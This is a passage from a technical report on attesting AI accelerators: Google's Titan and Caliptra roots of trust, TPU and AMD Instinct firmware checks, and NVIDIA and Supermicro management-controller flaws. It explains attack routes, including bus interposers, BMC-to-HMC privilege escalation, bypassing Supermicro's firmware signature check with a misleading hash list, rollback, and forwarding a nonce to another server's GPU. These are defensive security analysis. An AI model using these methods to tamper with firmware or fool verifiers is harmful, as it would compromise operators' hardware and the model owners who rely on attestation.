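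Owners also have some control over Caliptra's firmware, which must be signed by both the vendor and an owner. The firmware image contains the owner's public key. If a hash of that key is fused into the chip, Caliptra rejects firmware that was not signed with the matching private key. Without a fused hash, it accepts the owner key in the image and includes the key's hash in a certificate, so a verifier can detect a change of key. In a TPU, Google would presumably be both vendor and owner, and its cloud customers would hold neither key.

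#### What version 2 adds

In passive mode, an external root of trust such as Titan handles updates and recovery. Caliptra 2 adds a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra works with a small controller that handles these jobs inside the chip.

1. Caliptra's permanent boot code starts and signals that it is ready for firmware.
2. Another part of the server, typically a BMC, sends Caliptra's firmware over a management bus. Caliptra checks, measures and starts it.
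3. The BMC sends a manifest for the rest of the chip's firmware, which Caliptra also checks and measures.
4. The BMC sends the controller's firmware, and Caliptra authorises it.
5. The controller fetches the remaining images and asks Caliptra to authorise each one.

In this mode, Caliptra can block unapproved firmware across the whole chip. The first steps use the Open Compute Project's recovery commands, so a chip can start from images supplied by the BMC even if its usual copy is corrupt. A compromised BMC could withhold the images but could not make Caliptra accept altered ones.

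Google wrote in September 2024 that Caliptra blocks any firmware it has not approved. That description fits subsystem mode better than passive mode, where the chip's own code has to block the firmware. Google doesn't state which version or mode its chips use.

### Why Google wants both chips

Titan reads firmware over the SPI bus, a few relatively slow wires on the circuit board. A technician with access to the machine could attach a small device, called an interposer, to those wires. The interposer could send Titan the genuine image during its check and then send the processor a different one, so Titan would report a good measurement for firmware the processor never ran.

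Google cites this attack as a reason to put a root of trust inside the chip. The CHIPS Alliance says the attack takes only reasonable skill. An on-die root can measure the firmware after it enters the chip, so swapping the firmware on the bus would change the measurement. The attacker would then have to interfere with the chip itself. Caliptra's threat model covers attacks that suddenly change the voltage or temperature or probe the package's pins, but it excludes attacks that open the package.

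The same weakness affects sealed credentials. After Titan decrypts a credential, it must send the secret to the CPU, and Google's threat model includes an attacker who intercepts it on the way. In 2024, Google was developing a standard method that combines an external chip with Caliptra. Caliptra can prove its identity to the external chip, which could then release secrets only to a genuine processor running the expected code. By January 2025, Google reported that newer machines with Titan used on-die roots of trust to defend against interposers, but it didn't identify those machines.

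Titan still does work that is hard to do from inside another chip. On Google's custom motherboards, a separate network of signals connects the roots of trust to a root of trust that stores backup firmware for critical devices. Google could use this connection to repair the machine even if an attacker disabled both the ordinary network and PCIe. Google's latest designs can rebuild an entire machine from one working Titan. Titan also has its own power supply components, so a fault elsewhere on the board is less likely to disable it.

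NVIDIA's engineer gave a different reason for using an external chip on the HGX board, saying that it already controls the flash and can report without the host's help. The CHIPS Alliance accepts that someone with physical access can defeat recovery wherever it is located. An external chip can therefore handle recovery with little loss of security, while detection benefits much more from being on the die.

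| | Titan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On the circuit board | Inside the protected chip |
| Main tasks | Checks flash, seals credentials, enforces revocation and helps recovery | Records what the chip booted and signs reports |
| Weak point | Wires to the flash and the processor | Boot code that supplies measurements, in passive mode |
| Design | Google's own | Public |

### Which TPUs have Titan or Caliptra

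Google has published one clear statement about a specific TPU generation. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company extended its Titanium architecture to TPU hardware starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. The paper also describes the TPU machines' attestation as based on Titan, but it doesn't mention Caliptra.

| TPU generation | Evidence for Titan | Evidence for Caliptra |
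|---|---|---|
| Fifth and earlier | General statement about accelerators | General statement about TPUs |
| Sixth (Trillium) | Titan supports attestation of TPU machines | General statement about TPUs |
| Seventh (Ironwood) | Implied by "starting with" Trillium | General statement about TPUs |
| Eighth (8t, 8i, 8tx and 8i Max) | Implied by "starting with" Trillium | General statement about TPUs |

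Google said in 2024 that Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware of CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, and it has committed to using Caliptra in its own cloud chips. It is therefore likely that some TPU has Caliptra or will have it, but no public document identifies which one. Google's current product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, mentions neither Titan nor Caliptra. It lists Trillium and Ironwood as generally available and all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

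Even for Trillium, Titan's exact position is unclear. Google describes attestation that extends from the first changeable code to the operating system. The operating system runs on the host's CPU, so this is good evidence that Titan checks the host, but it doesn't show that a Titan chip also checks the TPU's firmware. A customer would have to ask Google which component measures that firmware and whether the measurement appears in the machine's report.

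### Private AI Compute and the NCC Group review

Private AI Compute lets Google's phone features use large Gemini models in the cloud while keeping the user's data private, even from Google. It is the best public evidence of how Google attests TPUs. The ordinary servers run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. For the TPUs, Google uses what it calls a hardened TPU platform, whose protections it describes as comparable to those of confidential computing. Nobody can open a command shell on these machines, even in an emergency.

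Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a phone decides whether to trust the system.

1. The phone has a public key built into its software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key.
2. Keystore uses the private key only for a frontend server that presents an authorisation token.
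3. Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network, issues the token after checking the frontend's attestation report.
4. The frontend passes the request to other servers and eventually to a TPU. Google gives these machines credentials only if their own attestation passes.

The phone relies on Google's services to check the TPU's measurements against reference values that Google keeps internally, and it never receives the measurements. NVIDIA's GPU customers, by contrast, can download the reference values and run the comparison themselves.

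Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design gives strong protection against a dishonest employee. Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware each have procedures meant to stop any one person from compromising them. Google as a whole could still expose the data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified frontend that sends a copy of every request elsewhere.

The reviewers consider some trust in Google unavoidable because the TPU has to process unencrypted data, and its designer could always build in a hidden way to extract that data. Cryptographic methods can remove the need for this trust in small tasks such as a digital signature, but they are not yet practical for AI inference, which takes millions to billions of times more computation.

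The review is useful evidence about the system's structure but much weaker evidence about the TPU's root of trust. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project. They covered the TPU platform as part of a 21-day architecture review. The more detailed work took 64 days and covered encrypted sessions, the frontend's code, the relay that hides users' network addresses, the log of approved software and controls on outgoing data. The consultants did not report testing Titan's firmware or a TPU's boot process, and AMD's confidential computing platform was outside their scope.

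The consultants also depended on Google's staff for some checks. To check that crashes did not save users' data, they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs, none of which produced a memory dump. The model-serving program had two settings that allowed a remote dump, which Google said collected only metadata. Google also said that no other program handled raw user data, but the consultants had no practical way to verify this.

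Outsiders can check some parts of Private AI Compute better than others:

| Question | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Is the phone talking to an approved server? | The phone can confirm that the server has access to the expected key |
| Which application programs does Google use? | Google publishes their hashes in a public ledger before they handle requests |
| What do those programs do? | Auditors whom Google admits can inspect the code |
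| Did the TPU machine boot the right firmware? | Google checks this internally and planned in 2025 to let experts inspect the evidence |
| Does the TPU contain a hidden way to extract data? | Nothing public settles this |

Google has opened more of the host software for at least one large customer. Google (2026) announced that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a similar service for Apple's users, would also run on Google Cloud, with Titan as a hardware root of trust. Google and Apple developed an open-source host stack for it so that outsiders could verify more of the system. Those machines use NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, so outsiders can't learn anything about TPU firmware from the project.

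### The TPU 8tx and machines outside Google's buildings

Private AI Compute protects users' data, and the models it runs are Google's own. The TPU 8tx, which Google announced in November 2026, is more relevant to another company that wants to protect its weights on a TPU. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a Google executive who said this was the first time that cloud TPUs had hardware-enforced confidential computing. This suggests that the TPUs Google already rents to customers lack that protection, whatever safeguards the hardened platform has.

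The 8tx uses AMD EPYC host processors. AMD's memory encryption extends the protected area from the host to the TPU, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure*. The system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, which relies on hardware isolation while it computes.

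Such a check needs a component in the TPU that can prove its identity. Caliptra would be suitable, but the companies have not named the component. TechRadar notes that other important security details are also unpublished, and that Google's documentation still said customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Google may not have updated that page, since the 8tx is not yet generally available.

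These details matter more because TPUs are moving outside Google's own data centres. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, says that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres, and TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to do so with the 8tx. Google's guards and repair staff do not control who opens the racks there, so an interposer on the board becomes a more realistic threat. The model weights might belong to a third company that trusts neither the site's operator nor an internal Google check that it cannot see. That company would need reference values for the TPU's firmware and a way to check a signed report against them itself.

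## AMD Instinct: from eight-GPU baseboards to the Helios rack

AMD sells its Instinct GPUs for AI servers in two main forms. The MI300X, MI325X, MI350X and MI355X sit on baseboards of eight, much like NVIDIA's HGX. The MI455X, launched in July 2026, is for Helios, a rack that connects 72 GPUs. AMD publishes much less about how either form checks its firmware than NVIDIA does about the GB200 switch tray. Most of the evidence for the baseboards comes from firmware release notes and security bulletins, while the evidence for the MI455X comes from launch documents that name many security features but explain few of them. The security features of AMD's EPYC server processors are not evidence that Instinct GPUs have the same ones.

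### The security processor and its firmware image

The MI300X contains an AMD Secure Processor (ASP), a small on-die processor for security functions. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6008, February 2025* (2025) lists an access-control error in the ASP among the vulnerabilities affecting its MI300X product. The GPU's main firmware comes as a single package, the integrated firmware image (IFWI).

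AMD does not publicly document how the ASP checks this image on an Instinct GPU. The closest account is *dGPU firmware flashing* in the Linux kernel documentation, which covers AMD GPUs whose PSP (an older name for the ASP) manages the update. An administrator writes the new image to a special file, which places it in memory, and then reads from the same file to start the update. The procedure applies to "Navi3x or newer GPUs", but Navi is a family of graphics chips, so this may not describe the MI300X or MI350.

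AMD's flashing tool covers Instinct, and AMD's user guide (2026) lists the MI50, MI100, MI210, MI250 and MI350. The tool must run as root on the server itself, so the GPU needs to check firmware signatures in case an intruder takes over the host. It very probably does, with AMD as the signer. But AMD's public Instinct documents don't explain which key the ASP trusts, where the GPU stores that key or how AMD would revoke it.

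AMD has published more about the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card, than about Instinct. AMD signs each of the card's firmware components with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, according to its *PLDM IFWI Update*. The update process does not compare version numbers, so it would install an older, validly signed image unless another check stopped it. Instinct may work differently because its GPUs have different controllers from the card's.

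### The eight-GPU baseboard

The baseboard follows the Open Compute Project's universal baseboard (UBB) design, so server makers can fit it into their own machines. Each GPU links directly to the other seven, according to AMD's white paper on the MI350 series. The board therefore needs no equivalent of NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips, so its owner has no switch firmware to check. The white paper does not mention a root of trust, secure boot or attestation.

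The firmware inventories are more useful. The table combines the May 2026 release notes for the MI300X (AMD, 2026) with those for the MI350X and MI355X (AMD, 2026).

| Entry | What it is | MI300X | MI350X and MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT | Root of trust | Listed | Listed |
| IFWI | GPU firmware | One image | One image for each model |
| apcfg | AMD does not explain it | Not listed | Listed, with a security version and a signing key number |
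| SMC | Baseboard's management controller | Listed | Listed |
| SMC FPGA, UBB FPGA | Programmable logic | Listed | Listed |
| Retimer | Chips that restore PCIe signals | Five versions | Five versions |
| Remote management | AMD does not explain it | Listed | Listed |
| VR | Voltage regulators | Listed | Listed |

The satellite management controller (SMC) manages only the baseboard, as the HMC does on an HGX board. ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* looks inside several MI300X and MI325X servers and shows that the SMC is a small removable card. Its main chip is apparently an ASPEED AST2600, a processor made for BMCs. Anyone with access to the open server, whether staff or an intruder, could replace the card by removing a few screws, and AMD has not said publicly whether the board would detect a substitute.

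#### The separate root of trust

The ROT entry shows that the board's root of trust has its own firmware, separate from the GPU's. The best clue to what it is comes from a bug report in AMD's November 2025 notes for the MI355X, in which "EROT certificates" appeared as "NOT VALID" on an "RF query", presumably a Redfish request (AMD, 2025). The name suggests an external chip like the one on HGX boards, and the certificates suggest that it can prove its identity. AMD does not document which flash chips the root of trust reads, whether it can hold a GPU in reset or whether it signs measurements.

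The certificates were sound, but some servers start with a default date from before the certificates became valid. Correcting the date solved the problem. An outside verifier can avoid such errors by using its own clock, which also protects against an intruder who turns back the server's clock to make an expired certificate look valid.

Warnings from the root of trust reach staff through the SMC, so an intruder who controls the SMC could presumably suppress them. In July 2024, AMD added a Redfish event for non-fatal root-of-trust errors on the MI300X (AMD, 2024). In October 2025, it fixed a timing problem that had caused false self-test errors from the MI350X's root of trust (AMD, 2025).

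The same October release added a warning for blocked downgrades, which had previously produced no Redfish event. The MI350X board can therefore reject at least some older firmware bundles, but AMD doesn't publish the rule for which ones are blocked or identify the chip that enforces it.

The apcfg entry may be related. Engineers often call the chip that a root of trust protects the "application processor", so the name could mean that chip's configuration. The entry's security version was still 0 in May 2026. If the number works in the usual way, AMD has not yet used it to retire an old configuration. The entry's signing key number changed from 0 in November 2025 to 20 by the March 2026 release. AMD may have replaced a key or moved from a test key to a permanent one, but the notes give no reason.

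#### Production and debug firmware

AMD builds the root of trust's firmware and the SMC's firmware in several variants. Notes for the MI325X from AMD label three of them, and the version numbers follow a pattern:

| Variant | ROT version | Last character of SMC version |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-production | 40730000 | C |
| Production debug | 20730000 | E |
| Production | 00730000 | F |

The May 2026 notes for the MI300X list ROT versions 20790000 and 00790000, and SMC versions ending in E and F. By this pattern, the release includes both ordinary and production-debug firmware. The MI350X and MI355X version numbers look similar.

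Production-debug firmware allows error injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to test how the machine recovers. A November 2025 fix shows this, because AMD turned error injection off before a test of the SMC. What else the firmware allows is not publicly documented, and it is unclear whether a board sold to customers would accept it. Owners of model weights should ask about both. In the meantime, they can read the version number, but an intruder in control of the SMC could report a false one.

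### Flaws in MI300X firmware

Two AMD bulletins from February 2025 cover flaws in the MI300X's firmware. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers those in the SMC, and the lower-numbered bulletin those in the ASP.

| Flaw | Part | What an attacker with some privileges could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-21927 | SMC | Crash management services with special characters in Redfish commands |
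| CVE-2024-21935 | SMC | Delete files from the controller's root directory |
| CVE-2024-21936 | SMC | Crash management services with a series of manipulated commands |
| CVE-2024-20508 | ASP | Write outside the permitted memory area |

The SMC flaws mainly threaten the machine's availability. Tenable's *CVE-2024-21927* (2025) gives the first of the three a severity score of 5 out of 10. An attacker with a low-privilege account could exploit it over the network but could not use it to read or alter data. AMD does not describe any of the three flaws as a way to install altered firmware or reach model weights.

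The ASP flaw is more worrying in principle, because the GPU's other protections may depend on that processor. AMD warns that it could compromise confidentiality and integrity as well as availability. AMD rates the flaw as medium severity, and an attacker needs existing privileges and cannot choose the memory location. Supermicro lists the motherboard's BIOS as unaffected by either bulletin, so owners have to look for fixes in the GPU firmware bundle rather than in a BIOS update.

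Finding the right bundle for the SMC flaws is harder than it should be, because the published version numbers differ:

- AMD's own data, which CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-21927* (2025) reproduces, marks "BKC 24.08" as unaffected by the first flaw.
- Supermicro gives version 24.12 for its MI300X server.
- Dell's *DSA-2025-085* (2025) gives 01.24.10.11.76 or later for its MI300X baseboard.

The first two numbers may refer to the same release. AMD's revision history dates release 24.12.04 to August 2024, so "24.08" could be the year and month. Dell's number doesn't fit either scheme well. Owners should go by the version number from their server's manufacturer.

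The fix also came out well before the warning. If it was in the August 2024 release, AMD published the bulletin about six months later. The public vulnerability database didn't list the first flaw until September 2025. Owners who installed each release promptly had the fix before the bulletin appeared, but those who waited for a vulnerability scanner to flag the flaw could have run flawed firmware for more than a year after the fix was available.

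### The MI455X and the Helios rack

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one EPYC processor. Six switch trays hold 12 Ethernet switches, and each switch connects to all 72 GPUs. On its product page, AMD calls Helios a reference design and "not a product for sale", and other companies build the racks. Buyers will therefore depend on the rack's builder as well as AMD, especially for management firmware.

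AMD has announced more security features for the MI455X than it documents for any of its eight-GPU baseboards. The table draws on an AMD white paper, a July 2026 product brief (AMD, 2026) and a launch statement (AMD, 2026).

| Announced feature | What AMD has disclosed | What is not publicly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | It is on the GPU's own silicon and supports SPDM | Boot sequence, signing keys, any second check by an external chip |
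| Secure boot | The MI400 series, which includes the MI455X, has it | Which firmware it covers |
| Identity and attestation | Each device has a DICE identity | List of measurements |
| Runtime attestation | Name only | Whether it examines code that is already running |
| Memory encryption | Name only | Which memory it covers |
| Link encryption | Optional AES-256-GCM between GPUs | Which other links it covers, and who holds the keys |
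| Trusted execution environment | It includes "Trusted I/O" and is meant to protect data from the host | How a customer confirms that it is on |

AMD expected volume deployments in the second half of 2026. Its documents don't establish which of these features work in the firmware on delivered racks, so the features are best treated as announced but unconfirmed.

#### Memory encryption

"Memory encryption" could refer to either of two places where weights sit, and neither the brief nor the white paper specifies which one AMD means. Each GPU has 432 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory inside its package, where it is hard to probe. The tray's EPYC processor has a terabyte of ordinary memory in 16 removable modules, which are much easier to reach and resemble the target of a known attack on AMD server processors. The distinction matters to buyers because encrypting only the ordinary memory would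 leave the weights readable in the GPU's memory.

#### Link encryption

AMD gives the most detail about the links between GPUs, which use UALoE, its method of sending memory traffic over Ethernet hardware. A cryptographic unit in each GPU's UALoE interface can encrypt the traffic with AES-256-GCM, which also lets the receiver detect changes. The encryption is optional, so a customer would want a signed report confirming that it is on.

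What an intruder gains by installing altered firmware on a switch depends on where the traffic is decrypted. If only the GPUs hold the keys, the intruder sees encrypted data and can do little more than delay or drop it. If each switch decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, the intruder could read any weights that pass through. The white paper places the cryptographic unit in the GPU's interface and mentions none in the switches, which suggests that only the GPUs hold the keys but does not confirm it.

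Each switch tray also has its own AMD Ryzen processor and boot drive. AMD describes no root of trust or attestation for these trays, whereas NVIDIA documents both for the GB200 switch tray.

The brief uses the broader phrase "universal link encryption", which may include the connection between the EPYC processor and its four GPUs. Model weights can cross that connection on their way to a GPU, and the processor can use it to access the GPU's memory directly. AMD has not published how it protects this connection.

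#### Reference values and Caliptra

Secure boot has to keep untrusted firmware from running on the MI455X, although AMD's white paper says the GPU's SPDM support helps do this. An SPDM report is useful only to a verifier that has reference values.

AMD's launch documents for the MI455X include no verifier, reference values or list of measurements. AMD has published this kind of material for another product, the MA35D. *SPDM Attestation* explains how to put that product's expected measurements in a signed CoRIM file, the format NVIDIA uses for the GB200 switch tray, and how each entry matches a numbered SPDM measurement. Unless AMD gives Helios customers something similar privately, they have nothing to compare the GPU's measurements with.

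AMD's Instinct white papers, firmware notes and launch documents don't mention Caliptra either, although AMD helped found the project and has committed to using it in server chips. The MI455X's on-die root of trust and DICE identity would be consistent with Caliptra but, as with NVIDIA's GPUs, they don't show that the chip contains it. An owner of model weights therefore can't assume that outside reviews of Caliptra apply to the MI455X, and would have to ask AMD which design the chip uses.

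## Management controller flaws in GPU servers

The bugs that AMD fixed in its MI300X baseboard controller could crash management services or delete files. In March 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a more serious flaw in the genuine, correctly signed firmware of its HGX management controller (HMC), which manages the eight-GPU board it sits on. Later that year, the firmware security company Binarly reported that some Supermicro BMCs would accept altered firmware because of a flaw in the code that checks whether firmware is genuine.

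### CVE-2024-0114: from the BMC to the HMC

The host BMC and the HMC are separate computers with separate administrators. On Hopper eight-GPU baseboards, CVE-2024-0114 let someone with administrator access to the host BMC gain administrator access to the HMC. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), the attacker could then run code, read information, alter data or disable the controller.

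NVIDIA found the flaw internally and published its bulletin on 4 March 2025. The flaw affects baseboard firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, and heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports that version 1.6.0 fixes it.

NVIDIA classifies the flaw under a standard type of weakness, "internal asset exposed to unsafe debug access level". Engineers use debug interfaces to examine hardware during development and repair, and a product may offer several levels of access. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the weakness as giving an internal asset the wrong level. On the HMC, an interface meant for NVIDIA's engineers may have been open to the host BMC, but NVIDIA has not published which one.

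The flaw scores 8.1 out of 10 for severity, which counts as high. The attack is simple and needs no help from a user, but the intruder must already control the BMC. NVIDIA rated the possible damage to integrity and availability as high and the loss of confidentiality as low.

There is no public evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation, and the chance of an attack in the next 30 days was 0.006%, according to a statistical model in May 2026. These findings are reassuring about attacks by ordinary criminals, but they are much weaker evidence about a state targeting one AI company, because such an attack might never become public.

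The same bulletin covers CVE-2024-0141, a flaw in the GPU's boot firmware with a score of 6.8. According to UAE Cyber Security Council (2025), an attacker with only a tenant's access to a GPU could use the flaw to stop the GPU from working. Version 1.6.0 also fixes this flaw.

### What signed firmware still prevented

The HMC has its own ERoT. If an intruder used CVE-2024-0114 to rewrite the HMC's firmware in flash, the ERoT should reject the altered image at the next restart. Cutting the power would remove malicious code that ran only in memory. Both protections would hold only if the exposed debug interface did not also reach the ERoT, and it is unclear from NVIDIA's public description whether it did.

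A management controller also stores data that the vendor cannot sign in advance, such as user accounts and network settings. An intruder who adds an account might therefore keep access after a restart, even if the firmware is genuine.

Signatures also don't limit what an administrator can do on a running HMC. An intruder with this access could probably falsify temperature readings, block updates or interrupt the GPUs during a training run. They could also withhold ERoT reports, but could not forge them or install altered GPU firmware without a valid signature.

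The danger to model weights is less direct, because weights don't normally pass through the HMC. In confidential mode, the GPU also restricts what information management controllers can get from it. Public documents don't establish how much of a GPU's state the HMC can reach when that mode is off, so an owner of weights should treat a compromised HMC as a possible risk to them.

### Later flaws on Hopper and Blackwell boards

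In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed the same kind of flaw, CVE-2025-23337, in the HMC of its Blackwell systems. Its description in GCVE (2025) has almost the same wording as that of the Hopper flaw, and both flaws have the same weakness class. NVIDIA has not explained why this kind of flaw recurred. The table lists the two HMC flaws with other flaws in HGX firmware.

| Flaw | Published | Part | Affected firmware or system | Possible effect |
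|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | March 2025 | HMC | Hopper 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 | Administrator access to the HMC |
| CVE-2024-0141 | March 2025 | GPU boot firmware | Hopper before 1.6.0 | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-23301 | September 2025 | GPU boot firmware | Hopper up to 1.7.1, Blackwell up to 1.2.0 | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-23337 | September 2025 | HMC | GB200 1.2, GB300 0.8, B300 0.6 | Administrator access to the HMC |
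| CVE-2025-33242 | March 2026 | Microcontroller for the ConnectX-8 network chips | B300 | Denial of service and altered data |

The Blackwell HMC flaw scores 6.7 (medium), lower than the Hopper flaw, although NVIDIA rated its effect on confidentiality higher. The difference comes from a setting called "scope", which raises the score when an attack crosses from one protected system into another. NVIDIA judged that the attack does this on Hopper but not on Blackwell. With the Hopper setting, the public scoring formula would give the Blackwell flaw 8.2 (high). An operator who rushes to install only high-severity fixes could therefore leave the Blackwell flaw unpatched because of this one setting.

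In CVE-2025-23301, a misconfiguration of the GPU's boot firmware also leads to an unsafe debug access level. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) gives it a score of 4.2. The exploit-tracking page *CVE-2025-23301* lists Hopper 1.6.0 among the affected versions, so an operator who stopped updating after the March fix would still have this flaw. Vulners' *PT-2025-35951* describes a similar misconfiguration in LS10, NVIDIA's code name for the Hopper generation's NVSwitch.

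The March 2026 flaw extends the problem to the B300's network hardware. According to GCVE (2026), an attacker could change unsupported settings in the ConnectX-8 microcontroller. The flaw belongs to a class of weaknesses in which debug modes can override locked hardware settings. The ConnectX chips are among those without an ERoT entry in the B300's firmware inventory.

None of these bulletins concerns the ERoT's own firmware. The ten NVIDIA bulletins that stack.watch lists from 27 October to 17 November 2026 do not either; they cover software such as the CUDA toolkit. The absence of such bulletins is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders can examine ERoT firmware for flaws.

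### How an intruder might reach the BMC

Both HMC flaws require administrator access to the BMC, which may be easier to get than it sounds. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and built nine working exploits.

In 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, and its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet (TechRadar, *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*). A month later, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, that let an attacker bypass the login or gain extra privileges.

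A well-run AI data centre keeps its BMCs on a separate network, so the count of exposed BMCs is a poor measure of how exposed AI clusters are. But intruders can also attack the software that manages a whole fleet of servers, which could give them a route to many BMCs at once. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in an NVIDIA tool that automates the management of physical servers. The worst, built-in credentials, had a severity score of 9.8. NVIDIA fixed all 14 in version 2.0.

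### The error in Supermicro's firmware check

On some Supermicro motherboards, the signature check that should stop a BMC administrator from installing altered firmware could fail. NVIDIA's offensive security team found this flaw (CVE-2024-10237), and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly found a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). Binarly's two findings have severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4, respectively (The Hacker News, 2025).

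A BMC image contains a bootloader (which runs first), an operating system kernel and other files. It may also contain areas that the vendor does not sign, so the BMC needs a list of the parts to include when it computes the hash. Supermicro's BMCs took this list from the uploaded image itself without adequately checking that the list was genuine, so whoever supplied the image could choose which parts were hashed.

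An attacker could supply a misleading list, so that the BMC found a valid signature on genuine data but later ran different code. This did not require stealing a signing key or breaking the cryptography. A safer check reads the list from a location the uploader cannot change, or confirms that the signature also covers the list.

CVE-2025-6198 affected the X13SEM-F, a Supermicro motherboard with a hardware root of trust for its BMC firmware. The faulty check ran in an environment isolated from the BMC's main operating system. This isolation can stop an intruder from tampering with the check, but it does not correct a mistake in the check's logic.

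The root of trust did not catch the altered code at startup either, because Supermicro had built it to check only the bootloader. Binarly changed part of the kernel, installed the image and confirmed through a hardware debug connection that the changed kernel ran.

Binarly had already found that the same motherboard used test keys to validate parts of its firmware at startup. Supermicro replied in part that additional code authenticated the image with production keys. CVE-2025-6198 weakened that defence because it also let an altered image pass the update check.

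Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an attacker could also trick an administrator into installing a malicious image. The attacker would then control the BMC, even after it restarted, and gain access to the server's main operating system. On a GPU server, that operating system may handle unencrypted model weights, so persistent control of the BMC could be more useful to a thief than control of the HMC.

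Binarly demonstrated the flaws on ordinary server motherboards, not on an eight-GPU machine. It says a wide range of Supermicro products use the checking method behind CVE-2025-7937, so owners of Supermicro GPU servers should ask whether their model is among them.

### Supermicro's repeated fixes

Supermicro confirmed both of Binarly's 2025 reports, asked for a demonstration image and released fixes. Binarly bypassed those as well.

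| Flaws disclosed | Result of Supermicro's fix |
|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237, January 2025 | Binarly bypassed it |
| CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, September 2025 | Binarly bypassed both fixes |
| CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, January 2026 | Binarly reviewed the new code and considers the problem fixed |

The early fixes added restrictions on the list but still allowed a misleading one. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) found that one release removed checks Supermicro had added in the previous round. The January 2026 versions restrict the list much more tightly, so that changing it or any major part of the firmware also changes the hash. The fixed versions are 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F motherboard and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F.

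Ivanov is still concerned that Supermicro kept the same signing keys and that, on the X13SEM-F, it put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the isolated environment. An intruder with full control of that operating system might be able to bypass the checks, and the people most likely to attempt a malicious update may already have that control.

### What a verifier would see

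A flaw in signed firmware requires different evidence from a flaw in the signature check. The table applies when the verifier receives a signed report from a root of trust that still works correctly.

| Situation | Signature check | What the report contains | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC runs genuine but vulnerable firmware | Passes | Normal values for that version | Reject the version if its policy requires a newer one |
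| Intruder exploits the HMC without changing its flash | Passes | The same normal values | Nothing from this report alone |
| Intruder writes an altered image to the HMC's flash | Should fail | A hash that matches no reference value | Reject the machine |
| Altered BMC firmware gets past a faulty check | Passes | Depends on which parts the root of trust measures | Reject the machine only if the measurement covers the altered part |

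In the last case, a separate chip that hashes the whole firmware image would reveal the change, even though the update check had accepted it. A root of trust would miss a changed kernel if it measured only the bootloader, or if its measurement code relied on the same misleading list as the faulty check. Measurements therefore need to be independent of the check they are meant to back up.

On a DGX H100, the host BMC's ERoT could provide this independent check. Buyers of other HGX servers should ask whether the host BMC has a root of trust and which parts of the firmware it measures.

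### Why a patch needs rollback protection

An intruder with BMC administrator access could reintroduce CVE-2024-0114 by downgrading the HGX firmware from version 1.6.0 to 1.5.0, unless the ERoT's minimum security version blocks the downgrade. Exploiting the flaw requires the same access.

ERoT reports on the GB200 switch tray include this minimum, but NVIDIA's public documents don't establish whether HGX release 1.6.0 raised it.

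Rollback is even more dangerous when the old release contains a faulty signature check. An intruder can install the genuine old firmware, then use its faulty check to install altered code, even if later releases fixed the flaw. Binarly found that the X13SEM-F allowed rollback from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33.

Supermicro's January 2026 releases block such downgrades only indirectly. The new code rejects older images because their parts are in places it no longer allows. The older images' signatures are still valid because Supermicro did not replace its keys, so a later release that relaxed the layout rules might accept those images again. Revoking the old key, or storing a minimum version in hardware, would block them regardless of layout.

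Operators who hesitate to give up the old release can test the new version on a few machines before raising the minimum version. Until then, the verifier can reject older versions on the machines already updated. This check detects a downgrade but does not prevent one, so an intruder can still restore the old version and exploit its flaw until the operator raises the minimum.

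## Attesting many accelerators as one machine

A root of trust reports on one chip, but a developer who rents an eight-GPU server uses it as one computer. Before the developer sends it model weights, a verifier has to evaluate the reports as a set. Every report received can be valid even if one device is in a different machine, another has sent no report, or the links between devices lead somewhere unexpected.

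### Twelve valid reports, one from another server

Suppose a developer rents server A, which has GPUs A1 to A8 and four NVSwitches. The operator has tampered with A8, which can no longer produce a report that passes verification. The operator also owns a healthy server, B. When the verifier sends its nonce to A8, the operator's software forwards it to B3, a GPU in server B, which signs a genuine report. The verifier then has eight GPU reports and four switch reports to check.

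| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificates and signatures | All twelve pass |
| Nonces | All twelve match |
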